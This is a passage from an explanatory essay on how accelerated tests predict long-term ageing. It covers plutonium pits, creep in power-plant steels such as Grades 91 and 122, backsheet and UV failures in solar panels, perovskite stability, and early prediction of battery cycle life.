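JASON returned to the subject in a November 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to Congress. By then experiments had found age-related changes in both natural and spiked plutonium. The panel saw no impending problem, but it thought the laboratories had given research on ageing too little priority and the computer models might be unreliable for older metal. It recommended extending the accelerated tests. It also urged the government to resume production "as expeditiously as possible", partly because rebuilding the facilities and expertise would take so long that some components would be about 80 years old even under favourable conditions.

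In 2021, NNSA drew up a ten-year research plan estimated to cost about $1 billion. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, noted that the oldest naturally aged plutonium was 65 years old and that NNSA would need more artificially aged samples to project further ahead. "No one has ever seen a 90-year-old pit," NNSA's Marvin Adams said in Physics Today's *Despite unknowns, NNSA plunges ahead on plutonium pits* (2023), referring to a weapon's plutonium core. He was also wary of assigning all pits a single lifetime, because some designs tolerate ageing better than others.

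The latest public assessment is the summary of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (March 2026). Tests before 2010 found no degradation in the properties that matter, but after 2010 some ageing effects began to appear in both naturally and artificially aged metal. The panel judged that the plutonium is ageing slowly and that the changes do not cast doubt on its present performance. It expects updated assessments by fiscal year 2030.

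The timing is a little puzzling, because the spiked samples were already older in equivalent years than any natural ones in 2006 and should have shown the effects first. Perhaps they did, but the early measurements were not sensitive enough or covered the wrong properties. The 2019 letter supports this explanation, since it credits the laboratories with ageing plutonium until the changes became clearly measurable. Spiked metal may also imitate some kinds of ageing less well than researchers had thought. The public summary does not identify the effects, and NNSA has withheld the full report (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*), so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

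The forecasts might not apply to newly produced metal. Most of the tests used metal from a plant that stopped production in 1989, and Heller noted that a new plant would probably use a simpler casting process, whose metal might need its own ageing studies. At 16 times the normal rate, new samples would take five years to reach an equivalent age of 80 years. Adding more plutonium-238 would shorten the wait but make it harder to match the rate of repair to the rate of damage. Researchers would also have to wait another 40 years for naturally aged samples like those that helped validate the original tests.

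## Power-plant steel: strength overestimated from short tests

Plutonium swelled less than an early formula predicted, so that error did no harm. Power engineers made a more serious error with a family of strong steels used in boilers and steam pipes. They used short tests to predict how much strength the steels would keep, and the predictions were too high. Plants were already using the steels by the time longer tests revealed the mistake.

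### Creep and the 100,000-hour target

A steel pipe that carries high-pressure steam at 600 °C stretches very slowly, even under a load it could bear indefinitely when cold. Engineers call this creep, and after enough years it splits the pipe. Designers can't prevent it, so they look for a stress low enough that the pipe will outlast the plant. They rely on the stress that breaks the steel after 100,000 hours, about 11 years, at the working temperature. The planned life is usually 250,000 hours (Whittaker and Wilshire, 2012, *Advanced Procedures for Long-Term Creep Data Prediction for 2.25 Chromium Steels*), so the design codes add a margin.

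The American boiler code sets an "allowable stress" for each steel at each temperature. Kimura describes it as the lowest of three values: 67 per cent of the average stress that causes rupture at 100,000 hours, 80 per cent of the minimum stress that does so, and the average stress that makes the steel creep by 0.01 per cent every 1,000 hours. Designers use the allowable stress to decide how thick a pipe's wall must be, so if it is set too high, the walls will be too thin.

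The only direct way to measure the 100,000-hour strength is to load pieces of hot steel and wait 11 years. In 1966, Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) started a programme of these tests on several batches of each steel, because batches that meet the same specification can differ in strength. *Material Degradation of Heat-Resistant Steels during Long-Term Creep Exposure* (Sawada, 2026) reviews what NIMS has learned. One carbon-steel specimen broke after 232,983 hours (nearly 27 years) at 400 °C. It contained graphite, which can start a fracture, although Japanese standards warn of graphite only above 425 °C.

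### The Larson–Miller formula

A manufacturer with a new steel can't wait 11 years, let alone 27, so it tests at higher temperatures and converts the results. The usual conversion is a formula that F. R. Larson and J. Miller published in 1952:

P = T × (C + log t)

T is the temperature in kelvin, t is the time to rupture in hours, and the logarithm is to base 10. C is a constant for the steel, traditionally 20. The formula assumes that P depends only on the stress, so two specimens under the same stress should have the same P even if one is hotter and breaks sooner.

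Suppose an engineer wants to know how long a test at 650 °C must run to represent 100,000 hours at 600 °C. At 600 °C, or 873 K, P is 873 × (20 + 5), or about 21,800. At 650 °C, or 923 K, P has the same value when 20 + log t is 23.65, so t is about 4,400 hours. Six months at 650 °C therefore replace 11 years at 600 °C, an acceleration factor of 23. The engineer can repeat the test at many stresses, plot P against stress, and read off the stress that corresponds to 100,000 hours at 600 °C.

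This is the Arrhenius formula in another form. It can be rearranged as log t = P/T − C, so P sets how strongly the life depends on temperature, as the activation energy does. In this example, P corresponds to an activation energy of about 418 kilojoules per mole. Engineers often fit C to the data instead of assuming 20, and a larger C implies a higher activation energy and a larger acceleration factor.

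### The downgrades of Grades 91, 92 and 122

Grade 91 is a steel with about 9 per cent chromium. Grade 92 adds tungsten, and Grade 122 has tungsten, copper and about 11 per cent chromium. The high strength of these three steels let designers raise the steam temperature to about 600 °C, which makes a power plant more efficient.

The early evidence for Grade 91 was thin. *Verification of Allowable Stresses in ASME Section III, Subsection NH* (Swindeman, Swindeman and colleagues, 2007) recounts that the company Combustion Engineering began developing it in 1975. Its 1976 report gave test results from three batches, up to about 6,000 hours, and a preliminary estimate of allowable stresses up to 300,000 hours, 50 times as long. When the developers applied for approval under the American boiler code in 1982, they had just over 80 rupture tests, the longest lasting 20,000 hours. European engineers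 challenged the American ratings in 1992, and a new analysis of pooled data led to some changes.

The problem became public in Japan in June 2004, when a pipe carrying reheated steam failed in a working power plant. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), found that the Grade 122 welds were weaker than the designers had assumed. NISA (2005) explained in a notice to operators that the steel away from the welds was also too weak, and the agency revised the allowable stress.

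That correction was still too optimistic. A committee collected longer tests in 2010, and Kimura and Takahashi's *Evaluation of Long-Term Creep Strength of ASME Grades 91, 92, and 122* reported that the 100,000-hour strength of Grades 91 and 122 was lower than the previous study had found. The strength of Grade 92 was almost the same. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) revised the ratings again in 2013 and 2014. The allowable stresses below, in megapascals (MPa), come from METI's table of the changes.

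| Steel | Temperature | Before the second correction | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 122 pipe | 600 °C | 68 | 64 |
| Grade 122 pipe | 625 °C | 46 | 33 |
| Grade 122 pipe | 650 °C | 27 | 16 |
| Grade 122 plate | 600 °C | 68 | 56 |
| Grade 91 plate | 600 °C | 63 | 53 |
| Grade 92 pipe | 600 °C | 78 | 78 |

The rating of Grade 122 pipe at 650 °C fell by 41 per cent. At the new rating, a thin-walled pipe would need a wall about 70 per cent thicker to carry the same pressure. Bendick, Gabrel and Vandenberghe reported that European engineers also lowered their strength values for Grade 92 and a similar steel, by almost 10 per cent at most.

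When the committee reviewed the data again in 2015, it kept the second correction for Grade 122 but lowered its strength figures for Grade 91 again. A Grade 91 steam pipe had leaked along a weld in October 2013, and investigators had called for a new assessment of the steel (METI, 2019). Kimura and Yaguchi, in *Revision of Long-Term Creep Strength Evaluation of Base Metal*, report that a preliminary study of the steel under service conditions cast doubt on the 2015 figures for Grade 91 pipe. The committee assessed the steel again and lowered them. Kimura and Yaguchi also describe proposals for tighter limits on the steel's chemical composition, to stop mills producing weak batches. In *Estimation of Creep Strength of ASME Grade 91 Type Steel*, Yaguchi, Hamaguchi and colleagues (2025) ran creep tests on steel that had already been in use for a long time.

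### Why the steel weakens late

All three grades get their strength from tempered martensite, a structure of narrow crystals full of defects that make the metal hard to deform. Small particles help hold this structure in place. Some are carbides rich in chromium, and others are much finer compounds of vanadium or niobium with carbon and nitrogen.

At 600 °C the martensite gradually turns into a softer structure, a process called recovery. Sawada explains that under high stress the martensite recovers evenly throughout the metal, while under low stress it recovers first along the boundaries of the original grains, leaving soft zones where creep can concentrate. Specimens under high stress break soonest, so short tests produce little of the damage that matters in a power plant.

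Large particles also grow at the expense of small ones, so the particles as a whole obstruct deformation less. After long exposure, chromium diffuses into the fine vanadium and niobium particles and begins to convert them into another compound, the Z phase. This uses up particles that were strengthening the steel. More chromium makes the Z phase form sooner, which may help explain why Grade 122 lost so much more of its rating than Grade 92. Nickel can have the same effect, and METI's revised table gives Grade 91 boiler tube a slightly higher rating at 600 °C if it contains very little nickel.

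NIMS tested two versions of an older steel with 2.25 per cent chromium at 550 °C. The martensitic version was far stronger than the ordinary one in short tests, but the two were equally strong in long tests because both had turned into the same soft structure. A laboratory that screened new alloys with short tests would have favoured the martensitic version for an advantage that disappears in service.

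Researchers also had to rule out a simpler explanation, that hot air corrodes the specimens during long tests. Kimura, Sawada and colleagues tested Grade 23, a tungsten steel with 2.25 per cent chromium, in helium. At 625 °C it lost strength just as it did in air, so they attributed the loss to the change in its structure. At 650 °C, corrosion also shortened its life. Corrosion can make long tests underestimate a pipe's strength, because a thin specimen loses a larger share of its metal than a thick pipe does. For the older chromium steel, Abe (2019) found that leaving out the corroded specimens raised the estimated 100,000-hour strength.

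### How large the error is

The activation energy changes when the mechanism changes. Maruyama and Yoshimi (2006) found that the activation energy for Grade 122 is high in short tests and low in long ones. The usual analysis does not account for this drop, so it overestimates how long the steel will last. Their estimates of the allowable stress for the same steel ranged from 48 to 74 MPa, depending on how they analysed the tests and which rule they used to set the stress.

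The Sandia researchers found the same kind of error in neoprene. In steel, though, stress matters as well as temperature, because stress determines where the metal recovers first.

Japan's official formulas for estimating the remaining life of Grade 122 now allow for the change by using separate Larson–Miller constants for short and long lives (METI, 2014). For pipe, C is 35.3 in the short range and 19.2 in the long range. For steel that would last 100,000 hours at 600 °C, raising the temperature to 650 °C therefore speeds up rupture about 150 times by the short-range formula, but only about 20 times by the long-range one.

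| Value of C | Hours at 650 °C that stand for 100,000 hours at 600 °C |
|---|---|
| 35.3 (short tests of Grade 122 pipe) | 660 |
| 20 (traditional value) | 4,400 |
| 19.2 (long tests of Grade 122 pipe) | 4,900 |

From the short tests alone, an engineer would think that four weeks at 650 °C were equivalent to 11 years at 600 °C. By the long-range formula, they are equivalent to about 16 months. For pipe at 600 °C, extending the short-range formula to 100,000 hours gives an average strength of about 127 MPa, while the long-range formula gives 98 MPa. For plate, the two figures are about 130 and 83 MPa.

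Analysts normally have both short and long tests, which makes their errors smaller but doesn't remove them. In *Method of Estimating the Long-term Rupture Strength*, Tamura (2015) fitted one curve to all the NIMS results for Grade 122 pipe and compared it with the longest test at each temperature. The curve overestimated the life by a factor of 1.6 at 600 °C, 2.8 at 625 °C and 1.8 at 650 °C, even though the fit included those long tests, because they were too few to outweigh the short ones. The same kind of curve worked much better for carbon steel, whose structure changes slowly.

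The choice of data can matter more than the amount. When Maruyama, Nakamura and Yoshimi (2016) estimated the 100,000-hour strength of Grade 91 tube at 600 °C, they got 87 MPa from all the tests and 70 MPa from only those in which the late mechanism dominated. For 500,000 hours at 550 °C, the estimate fell from 129 to 79 MPa. In 2007, Swindeman and colleagues had concluded from nearly 1,700 rupture tests that the data were sufficient to extend the American nuclear code's stresses for this steel to 600,000 hours below 650 °C. That code has a larger margin than the boiler code, because it takes 67 per cent of the minimum strength rather than 67 per cent of the average, but the margin would have to cover a large disagreement about the strength.

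### Splitting the data

Since one curve can't describe both mechanisms, Japanese researchers divide the tests into two groups and fit each separately. The official committee divides them at half the proof stress, which is the stress that leaves a permanent stretch of 0.2 per cent in an ordinary pulling test. Above half the proof stress, the whole metal deforms easily. Below it, creep tends to occur in weak places such as grain boundaries. The rule is easy to apply to a steel with few long tests, and for Grade 122 it reduced Tamura's largest error from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 1.8.

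Maruyama's group divides the tests wherever the activation energy changes, and its strength estimates are often lower than those from the half-proof-stress rule. For one set of Grade 91 tests at 600 °C, Maruyama, Sekido and Yoshimi (2017) estimated a strength of 68 MPa with their own method and more than 80 MPa with the half-proof-stress rule, which overestimated the longest results. The committee had used that rule to assess Grade 91, and the repeated cuts to the steel's rated strength suggest that the rule can overestimate. However, the group's method needs enough long tests to measure the activation energy at long times. Sawada recommends it where such tests exist and the committee's rule otherwise.

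Results from longer tests arrived after each of the committee's assessments, so they could be used to check its rule's forecasts. The first estimates, from 2004 and 2005, held up for Grade 92 but were too high for Grades 91 and 122. The next ones, from 2010, were too high only for Grade 91. Maruyama's group, by contrast, compared its method with existing results, some of which it had used to fit the method. This comparison shows that the method can describe the late weakening, but not that it can predict it.

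### Whether 5,000 hours could be enough

Whittaker and Wilshire, at Swansea University, argue that seven months of testing can be enough if engineers stop comparing specimens at the same stress. Steel gets weaker as it gets hotter, so a load of 100 MPa is a larger fraction of its strength at 650 °C than at 600 °C. They therefore divide the stress by the tensile strength, the most the steel can bear in a quick test at the same temperature. Their equation for the time to rupture is:

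σ/σ_TS = exp{−k × [t × exp(−Q/RT)]ᵘ}

Here σ is the applied stress, σ_TS is the tensile strength, t is the time to rupture, Q is the activation energy, R is the gas constant, and k and u are constants fitted to the tests. As expected, the equation predicts that a specimen loaded to its tensile strength breaks at once and that one with no load never breaks.

For Grade 22, the older chromium steel, the analysis used an activation energy of 280 kilojoules per mole. At that value, raising the temperature from 600 to 650 °C makes rupture only about 8 times faster if the stress stays the same fraction of the tensile strength. Much of the larger speedup in ordinary tests then comes from the steel losing strength as it gets hotter, which engineers can measure in minutes.

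Whittaker and Wilshire (2011), in *Long-term creep life prediction for Grade 22 (2.25Cr-1Mo) steels*, fitted this equation only to specimens that had broken within 5,000 hours. The curves agreed well with NIMS tests lasting more than 100,000 hours on tube and two kinds of plate. This twentyfold extrapolation succeeded for a steel that changes considerably during creep.

But NIMS had published those long results between 1986 and 2003, so the Swansea researchers knew the answer when they chose how to fit the short tests. The choice mattered because the tube needed three sets of constants. At stresses below about a fifth of the tensile strength, the steel's structure had broken down and specimens failed much sooner than the middle set implied. The short tests could reveal this only if some of them reached the same breakdown, for instance at a higher temperature. The researchers could check that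 this had happened for Grade 22, but they would have to assume it for a new steel with no long results.

In 2012, Whittaker and Wilshire used the method to forecast the 100,000-hour strength of Grades 23 and 24. The longest tests of those steels had run for less than 30,000 hours, so nobody could check the forecasts at the time. Grade 23 is a hard test of the method because it loses strength late at 625 and 650 °C. A match at 100,000 hours would be much better evidence for the method than another match with old data.

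Short tests may still give early warning of weakening. Tamura found several signs of it in Grade 122 at about a tenth of the time at which it set in. He also predicted that the steep loss of strength at 600 °C would ease after about 80,000 hours. He had only two long results for pipe at that temperature, but similar patterns in plate and tube supported the prediction. The way the steel stretches may also serve as an early indicator. In *Creep Deformation Analysis of Grade 91 Steels and Prediction of Creep Strength*, Kimura, Sawada and Kushima fitted an equation to the whole course of creep and predicted rupture more accurately than with the Larson–Miller formula.

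Machine-learning models can combine such clues with a steel's composition and heat treatment, but their accuracy depends heavily on how researchers validate them. If researchers hold out a random fifth of the tests and train on the rest, the training data will include long tests of the same steel, and the model only has to fill gaps between them. It would be fairer to hold out every test longer than, say, 10,000 hours, or every test of a particular grade. A model trained in the 1990s on short tests of Grade 122 would have had no example of the weakness that appeared later. If the training data had also included NIMS's long tests of the older chromium steel, whose martensite had also lost its advantage, the model might have learned to predict that weakness.

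## Solar panels: new materials that passed the tests and failed outdoors

Solar panel makers face the same problem as steelmakers, with less time to solve it. Most panels carry a 25-year warranty, but manufacturers keep changing the materials to cut costs, so they sell each new design long before anyone knows how well it lasts. Panels are also exposed to more kinds of stress than steam pipes are. Sunlight, heat, frost, moisture, wind and high voltage act on their glass, plastic, metal and silicon, often at the same time.

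### What the qualification tests cover

Most commercial panels can pass IEC 61215, a set of tests published by the International Electrotechnical Commission. *Reliability Testing Beyond Qualification as a Key Component in Photovoltaic's Progress Toward Grid Parity* (Wohlgemuth and Kurtz, 2011), from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), describes the tests and the failures they target.

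| Test | Conditions | Some failures it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal cycling | 200 swings between −40 and 85 °C | Broken connections, cracked cells, failed solder |
| Damp heat | 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity | Corrosion, layers coming apart |
| Ultraviolet sequence | 15 kilowatt-hours of ultraviolet light per square metre, then 50 thermal cycles and 10 humid freezes | Layers coming apart, discoloured plastic |
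| Hail | 25 mm ice balls at 23 metres per second | Broken glass and cells |

Engineers designed these tests to reproduce failures they had already seen outdoors. A panel that passes can resist those failures to a set degree, but nobody has shown that it will last 25 years. The 2021 edition of the standard, IEC's *Terrestrial photovoltaic (PV) modules*, warns against treating the results as a quantitative prediction of lifetime.

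Thermal cycling comes closest to having a conversion from test time to years outdoors. Researchers compared the test with field records and weather data and equated 200 cycles with 10 or 11 years, so about 500 would represent 25 years. Damp heat has no such conversion. Wohlgemuth and Kurtz thought that panels outdoors probably never meet 85 per cent humidity at 85 °C, because they dry out as they get hot. Peck's relationship could convert the test hours into years for a single known kind of corrosion, but moisture can make a panel fail in several ways. Panels can also pass the damp-heat test only narrowly. When researchers extended it from 1,000 to 1,250 hours for ten qualified types of panel, only two passed.

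Even a good conversion from test time to outdoor years would apply only to one place and one set of materials. Kurtz (2015), in *Why a Qualification Test Can NOT be used for Lifetime Assessment*, calculated that a test representing 25 years in Munich might represent about 2 years in Phoenix, if heat drives the failure with an activation energy of 1.1 eV. A new additive in the plastic could lower the activation energy to 0.6 eV without anyone noticing. The acceleration factor would then change about tenfold, and a panel expected to last 25 years might last 3.

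Wohlgemuth and Kurtz therefore suggested testing each new design beside an old one that had already survived for decades, and continuing until both lost power. If the new panel does at least as well, it will probably last as long outdoors. This method doesn't require knowing the acceleration factor, but it still depends on the new panel failing in the same ways as the old one.

### The block purchases

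The qualification tests grew out of a US government project that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran from 1975 to 1986. JPL bought panels from manufacturers in five batches, or blocks, between 1975 and 1981. *Electricity from Photovoltaic Solar Cells* (Ross and Smokler, 1986) reports that JPL tested more than 30 designs against detailed specifications and investigated 1,200 reported problems.

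JPL made the tests harder as it learned how panels failed. In *Trends in Field Failure Modes*, Wohlgemuth (2017) compared the first and last blocks. Block I panels had to survive 100 thermal cycles and 72 hours of humidity. Block V panels had to survive 200 thermal cycles, ten humidity cycles between −40 and 85 °C, and new tests for hail, electrical insulation and local overheating. The designs improved too. In early panels, a single ribbon joined each cell to the next, so one broken solder joint could disable the whole panel. Block V panels had several ribbons per cell and diodes that let current bypass a faulty section.

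Wohlgemuth cites a 1993 study by Whipple in which 45 per cent of panels that had not qualified for Block V failed in their first ten years, compared with less than 0.1 per cent of those that had.

Other records suggest a smaller difference. Forman and Themielis, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, reported that about 2 per cent of some 11,000 early panels had failed electrically over four years. At that rate, about 5 per cent would fail in ten years. However, failures may have become more common with age, and the two studies may have counted them differently. For panels installed between 2000 and 2015, NREL found a median failure rate of 5 in 10,000 a year, or 0.5 per cent in ten years. Still, Jordan, Silverman and colleagues attributed the high failure rates of the early 1980s to panels from before Block V in *Photovoltaic Failure and Degradation Modes*. The improvement was clearly large, even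 if it was not 450-fold.

JPL estimated that typical panel lifetimes had risen from one or two years in the mid-1970s to 20 or 30 by the end of the project. It extrapolated this from panels only a few years old, but NREL has since reported that well-built panels have worked for 30 years.

### Backsheets that cracked within seven years

The backsheet is the plastic layer behind the cells that insulates the circuit from the weather. If it cracks, the panel can give someone a shock or start an electrical arc. Around 2010, some manufacturers began replacing the usual fluorine-based plastics with polyamide, a type of nylon that was cheaper and easier to recycle. One of the first of these backsheets, AAA, had two outer layers of polyamide and a core of polyamide, polypropylene and glass fibre.

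The AAA backsheet passed certification and then cracked outdoors, sometimes after only four years. *Towards validation of combined-accelerated stress testing* (Owen-Bellini, Moffitt and colleagues, 2021) cites a failure rate above 90 per cent within seven years. Manufacturers had used the backsheet in more than 12 gigawatts of panels, which would be 40 to 48 million panels at 250 to 300 watts each, a typical size at the time. The backsheet's maker went bankrupt, which made it harder for owners to recover the cost of replacing the panels.

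The cracks formed only when several kinds of damage combined. Ultraviolet light and heat broke down the outer polyamide and left small cracks in its surface, a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. Warmth and moisture made the polypropylene in the core more crystalline, which probably made it more brittle. Then, as the panel heated and cooled, the layers expanded and contracted by different amounts and pulled the small cracks open. The strain was greatest in the cold, above the metal ribbons that connect the cells.

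The qualification tests include all of these stresses but mostly apply them separately and to different panels. A panel in the damp-heat chamber, for example, gets no sunlight, so its polyamide surface doesn't develop the damage that starts the cracks.

Owen-Bellini and colleagues kept one sample in the dark at 90 °C for 2,000 hours and exposed another to ultraviolet light at 45 °C for 1,500 hours. Neither showed much of the chemical damage found in panels from the field. A third sample, exposed to heat, ultraviolet light, moisture and temperature swings, cracked right through. It had spent only 1,440 hours at 90 °C and received less than a quarter of the second sample's ultraviolet dose. Running the separate tests for longer would therefore have been a poor substitute for combining them.

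### Testing with every stress at once

The third sample was a four-cell panel in NREL's combined-accelerated stress test, which Owen-Bellini (2019) described in *Advancing Reliability Assessments of Photovoltaic Modules and Materials through Combined-Accelerated Stress Testing* as "a bad day, everyday". The test chamber varies the temperature from −20 to 90 °C and the humidity from 28 to 95 per cent while it shines bright light on the panels, sprays them with water, presses on the glass and applies a high voltage. The designers kept each stress within the range found in nature, to avoid causing failures that would never happen outdoors.

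The AAA backsheet cracked after about five months in the chamber, compared with four to seven years outdoors. The chamber therefore sped up cracking by a factor of roughly 10 to 17, close to Evans's rule of ten. A similar panel had no large cracks after 84 days, although its front layer also let through less ultraviolet light. AAA might well have passed a three-month version of the test.

To check whether the cracks had the same cause as those outdoors, the researchers compared the laboratory panels with four that had been used in China, Italy and Arizona. The outer layers had undergone similar chemical changes, but not all the cracks matched. In the laboratory they formed over the metal ribbons, while in both Italian panels they started on the inner side of the backsheet, in the gaps between cells. Acid released by the plastic around the cells may have helped cause the cracks in the Italian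 panels. Other researchers have found cracks over the ribbons in panels used outdoors, so the test reproduced one of the two patterns.

Owen-Bellini argued that this test would probably have kept AAA off the market. That seems plausible, but the researchers already knew the material was bad when they tested it. His results for a second backsheet, made with a fluorine-based plastic called PVDF, show how a combined test can miss a weakness. Two samples survived three and six months of a hot, wet "tropical" programme without cracking. Both then cracked after one round of a drier programme that imitated several seasons. The moisture in the tropical programme had apparently kept the plastic flexible.

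Combined tests are also slow and hard to run in large numbers. NREL's chamber holds up to six four-cell panels and eight single-cell ones, and a run can take half a year. Such tests are practical for checking a few finished designs, but not for screening thousands of candidate materials.

### Ultraviolet losses in newer silicon cells

The most common new panels now use TOPCon (tunnel oxide passivated contact) cells. Very thin layers on the surface of these cells stop electric charge from being lost there. In many TOPCon panels, ultraviolet light damages these layers, apparently by breaking bonds between silicon and hydrogen, so the panels produce less power.

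The qualification tests use too little ultraviolet light to reveal much of this damage. Gebhardt, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *UV-induced degradation*, count only wavelengths up to 365 nanometres, because longer ones carry too little energy to break the bonds. With their lamps, about 11 of the standard dose's 15 kilowatt-hours per square metre fall in this range. A panel on their roof in Freiburg, Germany, received 33 in a year, and panels at a Spanish power plant received about 47. The standard dose therefore equals about four months of outdoor exposure in Freiburg and less than three in Spain.

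Laboratories have tried larger doses of ultraviolet light. In *UV-Induced Degradation in N-Type TOPCon Modules*, Sinha, Jaubert and colleagues gave panels a dose of 120 kilowatt-hours and measured power losses from 0.8 to 16 per cent, depending on the materials. Casey (2026) reported in *Damp heat and UVID show highest 'red flag' rates* that the testing company RETC found serious problems in 8 per cent of panels after ultraviolet exposure and 11 per cent after damp heat.

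However, some of the measured loss comes from leaving the panels in the dark after the test. Kiwa PVEL (2025), another testing company, measured one TOPCon panel three times. The loss was 3.7 per cent after the ultraviolet exposure, 5.6 per cent after two days of dark storage and 7.0 per cent after two weeks. Storage therefore caused nearly half of the final loss.

Kern and colleagues (2026), in *UV-Induced Degradation and Associated Metastability in TOPCon Photovoltaic Modules*, traced this effect to an aluminium oxide layer in the cells. The layer works partly by holding a negative charge, and the researchers suggest that some of this charge leaks away in the dark and that light restores it. The loss developed in the dark with time constants of 45 and 345 hours, and disappeared under ultraviolet lamps with time constants of 36 seconds and 5 minutes. The permanent loss was 2.3 to 3.2 per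 cent after a dose equivalent to one year outdoors. pv magazine's *NREL researchers quantify UV-induced degradation levels in TOPCon solar cells* (2026) reports that the researchers considered even this permanent loss severe enough to exceed typical warranty limits.

Gebhardt and colleagues exposed two TOPCon panels to 44 kilowatt-hours of damaging ultraviolet light indoors and then put them on the Freiburg roof beside two new ones, which let them compare the laboratory results with real-time data.

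| Panel and measurement | Power loss |
|---|---|
| Exposed indoors, measured without first restoring the dark loss | about 6.5% |
| The same type of exposed panel, first week outdoors | 2.2% |
| New panel, after a year outdoors | about 1.4 to 1.6% |

About two-thirds of the loss measured in the laboratory disappeared outdoors. The remaining loss of 2.2 per cent agrees well with the results from the new panels. The new panels received three-quarters of the indoor dose over the year, so they would have lost about 1.65 per cent if loss were proportional to dose. The exposed panels lost almost nothing more during their year on the roof, which may mean that the damage levels off, but the sample was tiny.

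The group also compared indoor and outdoor losses for three other types of panel at four sites, after up to 28 months. The indoor test again estimated the outdoor loss well, or slightly overestimated it for TOPCon, as long as the researchers gave each panel five minutes of bright light before measuring its power. The power lost in the dark doesn't seem to matter in use. Four panels removed from a power plant lost about 0.6 per cent during an afternoon in the dark, but monitoring on a clear morning found no sign that a night had reduced the output of damaged panels. Gebhardt and colleagues conclude that the indoor test can predict long-term performance. The evidence is good for the first two years or so, but it can't yet rule out other changes over a 25-year warranty.

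### Perovskite cells and the day-night cycle

Perovskites are a family of crystals that researchers can make into cheap, efficient solar cells by coating a surface with a solution. AI-run materials searches often focus on them because there are so many possible recipes. A cell is quick to make, but finding out whether it lasts takes a long time. Heat, moisture and light can break the crystal down, and some of its ions move around while the cell is working.

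Researchers usually test these cells with the ISOS protocols, named after the International Summit on Organic Photovoltaic Stability. Specialists agreed on the first set, for organic cells, in 2011, and another group extended them to perovskites in 2020. The protocols cover storage in the dark, constant light, temperature cycles, light-dark cycles, voltage applied in the dark, and outdoor exposure, each at several levels of difficulty. They help laboratories run and report comparable tests, but they don't include a pass mark or a way to convert results into years outdoors. A common measure is T80, the time until a cell's output falls to 80 per cent of its starting value.

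Perovskite cells often recover some of their lost output in the dark, so using hours of light to convert test time into outdoor time can be badly wrong. Suppose a cell loses 1 percentage point of its output during 12 hours of daylight and regains 0.8 overnight. After 20 days outdoors, it has lost 4 points. Under a constant lamp, the cell gets the same 240 hours of light in ten days, but it has no nights to recover and loses 20 points. The error also changes with the temperature, the length of the night and the age of the cell, so no single acceleration factor can correct it.

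Predictive models have to deal with the same problem. *LLM tools in the prediction of the stability of perovskite solar cells* (2025) describes using ChatGPT to organise the concepts needed to predict outdoor lifetimes. The resulting scheme separates phases of degradation from phases of recovery, so that a model doesn't count a reversible loss as permanent. But specialists still disagree about some of the mechanisms such a model would need to include.

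Direct comparisons have given mixed results. *Towards linking lab and field lifetimes of perovskite solar cells* (Jiang et al., 2023) found that indoor tests could predict how the cells aged over six months outdoors. Tests that combined light with heat were the most informative. An improved version of the cell had a projected T80 of about 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 8,200 hours at 50 °C, which implies an activation energy of about 0.6 eV. The longer figure is only about two years of daylight.

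Shen and colleagues, in *Strain regulation retards natural operation decay of perovskite solar cells* (2024), found that their cells degraded much faster under day-night cycles than under constant light. The crystal expanded and shrank with each cycle, and the repeated strain created defects. Under constant light, the strain gradually relaxed. T80 under cycling was ten times as long with an additive that reduced the strain. An automated laboratory that ranked cells only by their lifetime under constant light could have overlooked that additive.

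## Batteries: predicting cycle life from the first cycles

A new battery, like a perovskite solar cell, is quick to make but slow to test. But every charge and discharge produces detailed electrical data, and researchers can predict a battery's life from the first few days of data. This is the clearest case so far of machine learning shortening a slow experiment.

A lithium-ion cell charges when lithium ions move from its positive electrode to its negative one, and it delivers current when they move back. Its capacity, the amount of charge it can deliver, shrinks as the cell is charged and discharged (cycle ageing) and while it sits idle (calendar ageing). Calendar ageing happens mainly because a film grows on the negative electrode and uses up lithium. Researchers often define the end of a cell's life as the point when its capacity falls to 80 per cent of its rated value, though some use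 85 or 90 per cent.

Many cells lose capacity slowly for hundreds of cycles and then lose it suddenly. Engineers call the bend in the capacity curve a knee. Like void swelling in plutonium, the knee is hard to predict because it follows a long period with little sign of when it will begin.

### A warning in the voltage curve

Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, tested 124 commercial cells of a single model. Each had an iron-phosphate positive electrode and a graphite negative one, and held 1.1 ampere-hours, about a quarter as much as a phone battery. The team charged the cells on 72 different schedules, all very fast, and discharged them at a rate that would empty a full cell in 15 minutes. The cells lasted from about 150 to about 2,300 cycles.

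Early capacity measurements were almost no help in predicting cycle life. After 100 cycles, 81 per cent of the cells could hold slightly more charge than at the start, and capacity at that point correlated only weakly (0.27) with the logarithm of cycle life.

The voltage was much more informative. It falls as a cell discharges, so the researchers could record how much charge the cell had delivered by the time it reached each voltage. They then subtracted the curve for the 10th cycle from the curve for the 100th:

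ΔQ(V) = Q₁₀₀(V) − Q₁₀(V)

Q(V) is the charge a cell has delivered by the time its voltage has fallen to V, and ΔQ(V) is the change in Q(V) over 90 cycles of ageing. The variance of ΔQ across voltages measures how unevenly the curve shifted, and would be zero if Q had changed by the same amount at every voltage. Cells with more uneven shifts tended to fail sooner. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between the variance of ΔQ and the life of the cell was −0.93.

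The researchers had a plausible physical explanation. The negative electrode in these cells is larger than necessary, so it can lose some material without reducing the cell's capacity. The loss changes the voltages at which the electrode stores lithium, which alters the voltage curve. Eventually the electrode no longer has room for all the lithium, and some of it plates onto the surface as metal during charging. Plating uses up more lithium, and capacity starts to fall quickly. The damage that leads to this knee can therefore be detected in the voltage curve while capacity still appears unaffected.

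Severson and colleagues fitted their models to 41 cells and tested them on 43 others. They ran 40 more cells after the models were finished, so the second test was a real forecast. For those 40 cells, a model that used only the variance of ΔQ had an average error of 11.4 per cent. Adding other measurements from the discharge reduced the error to 8.6 per cent, but adding charging time, temperature and resistance as well raised it to 10.7 per cent. Guessing the average life of the training cells would have been wrong by about 36 per cent.

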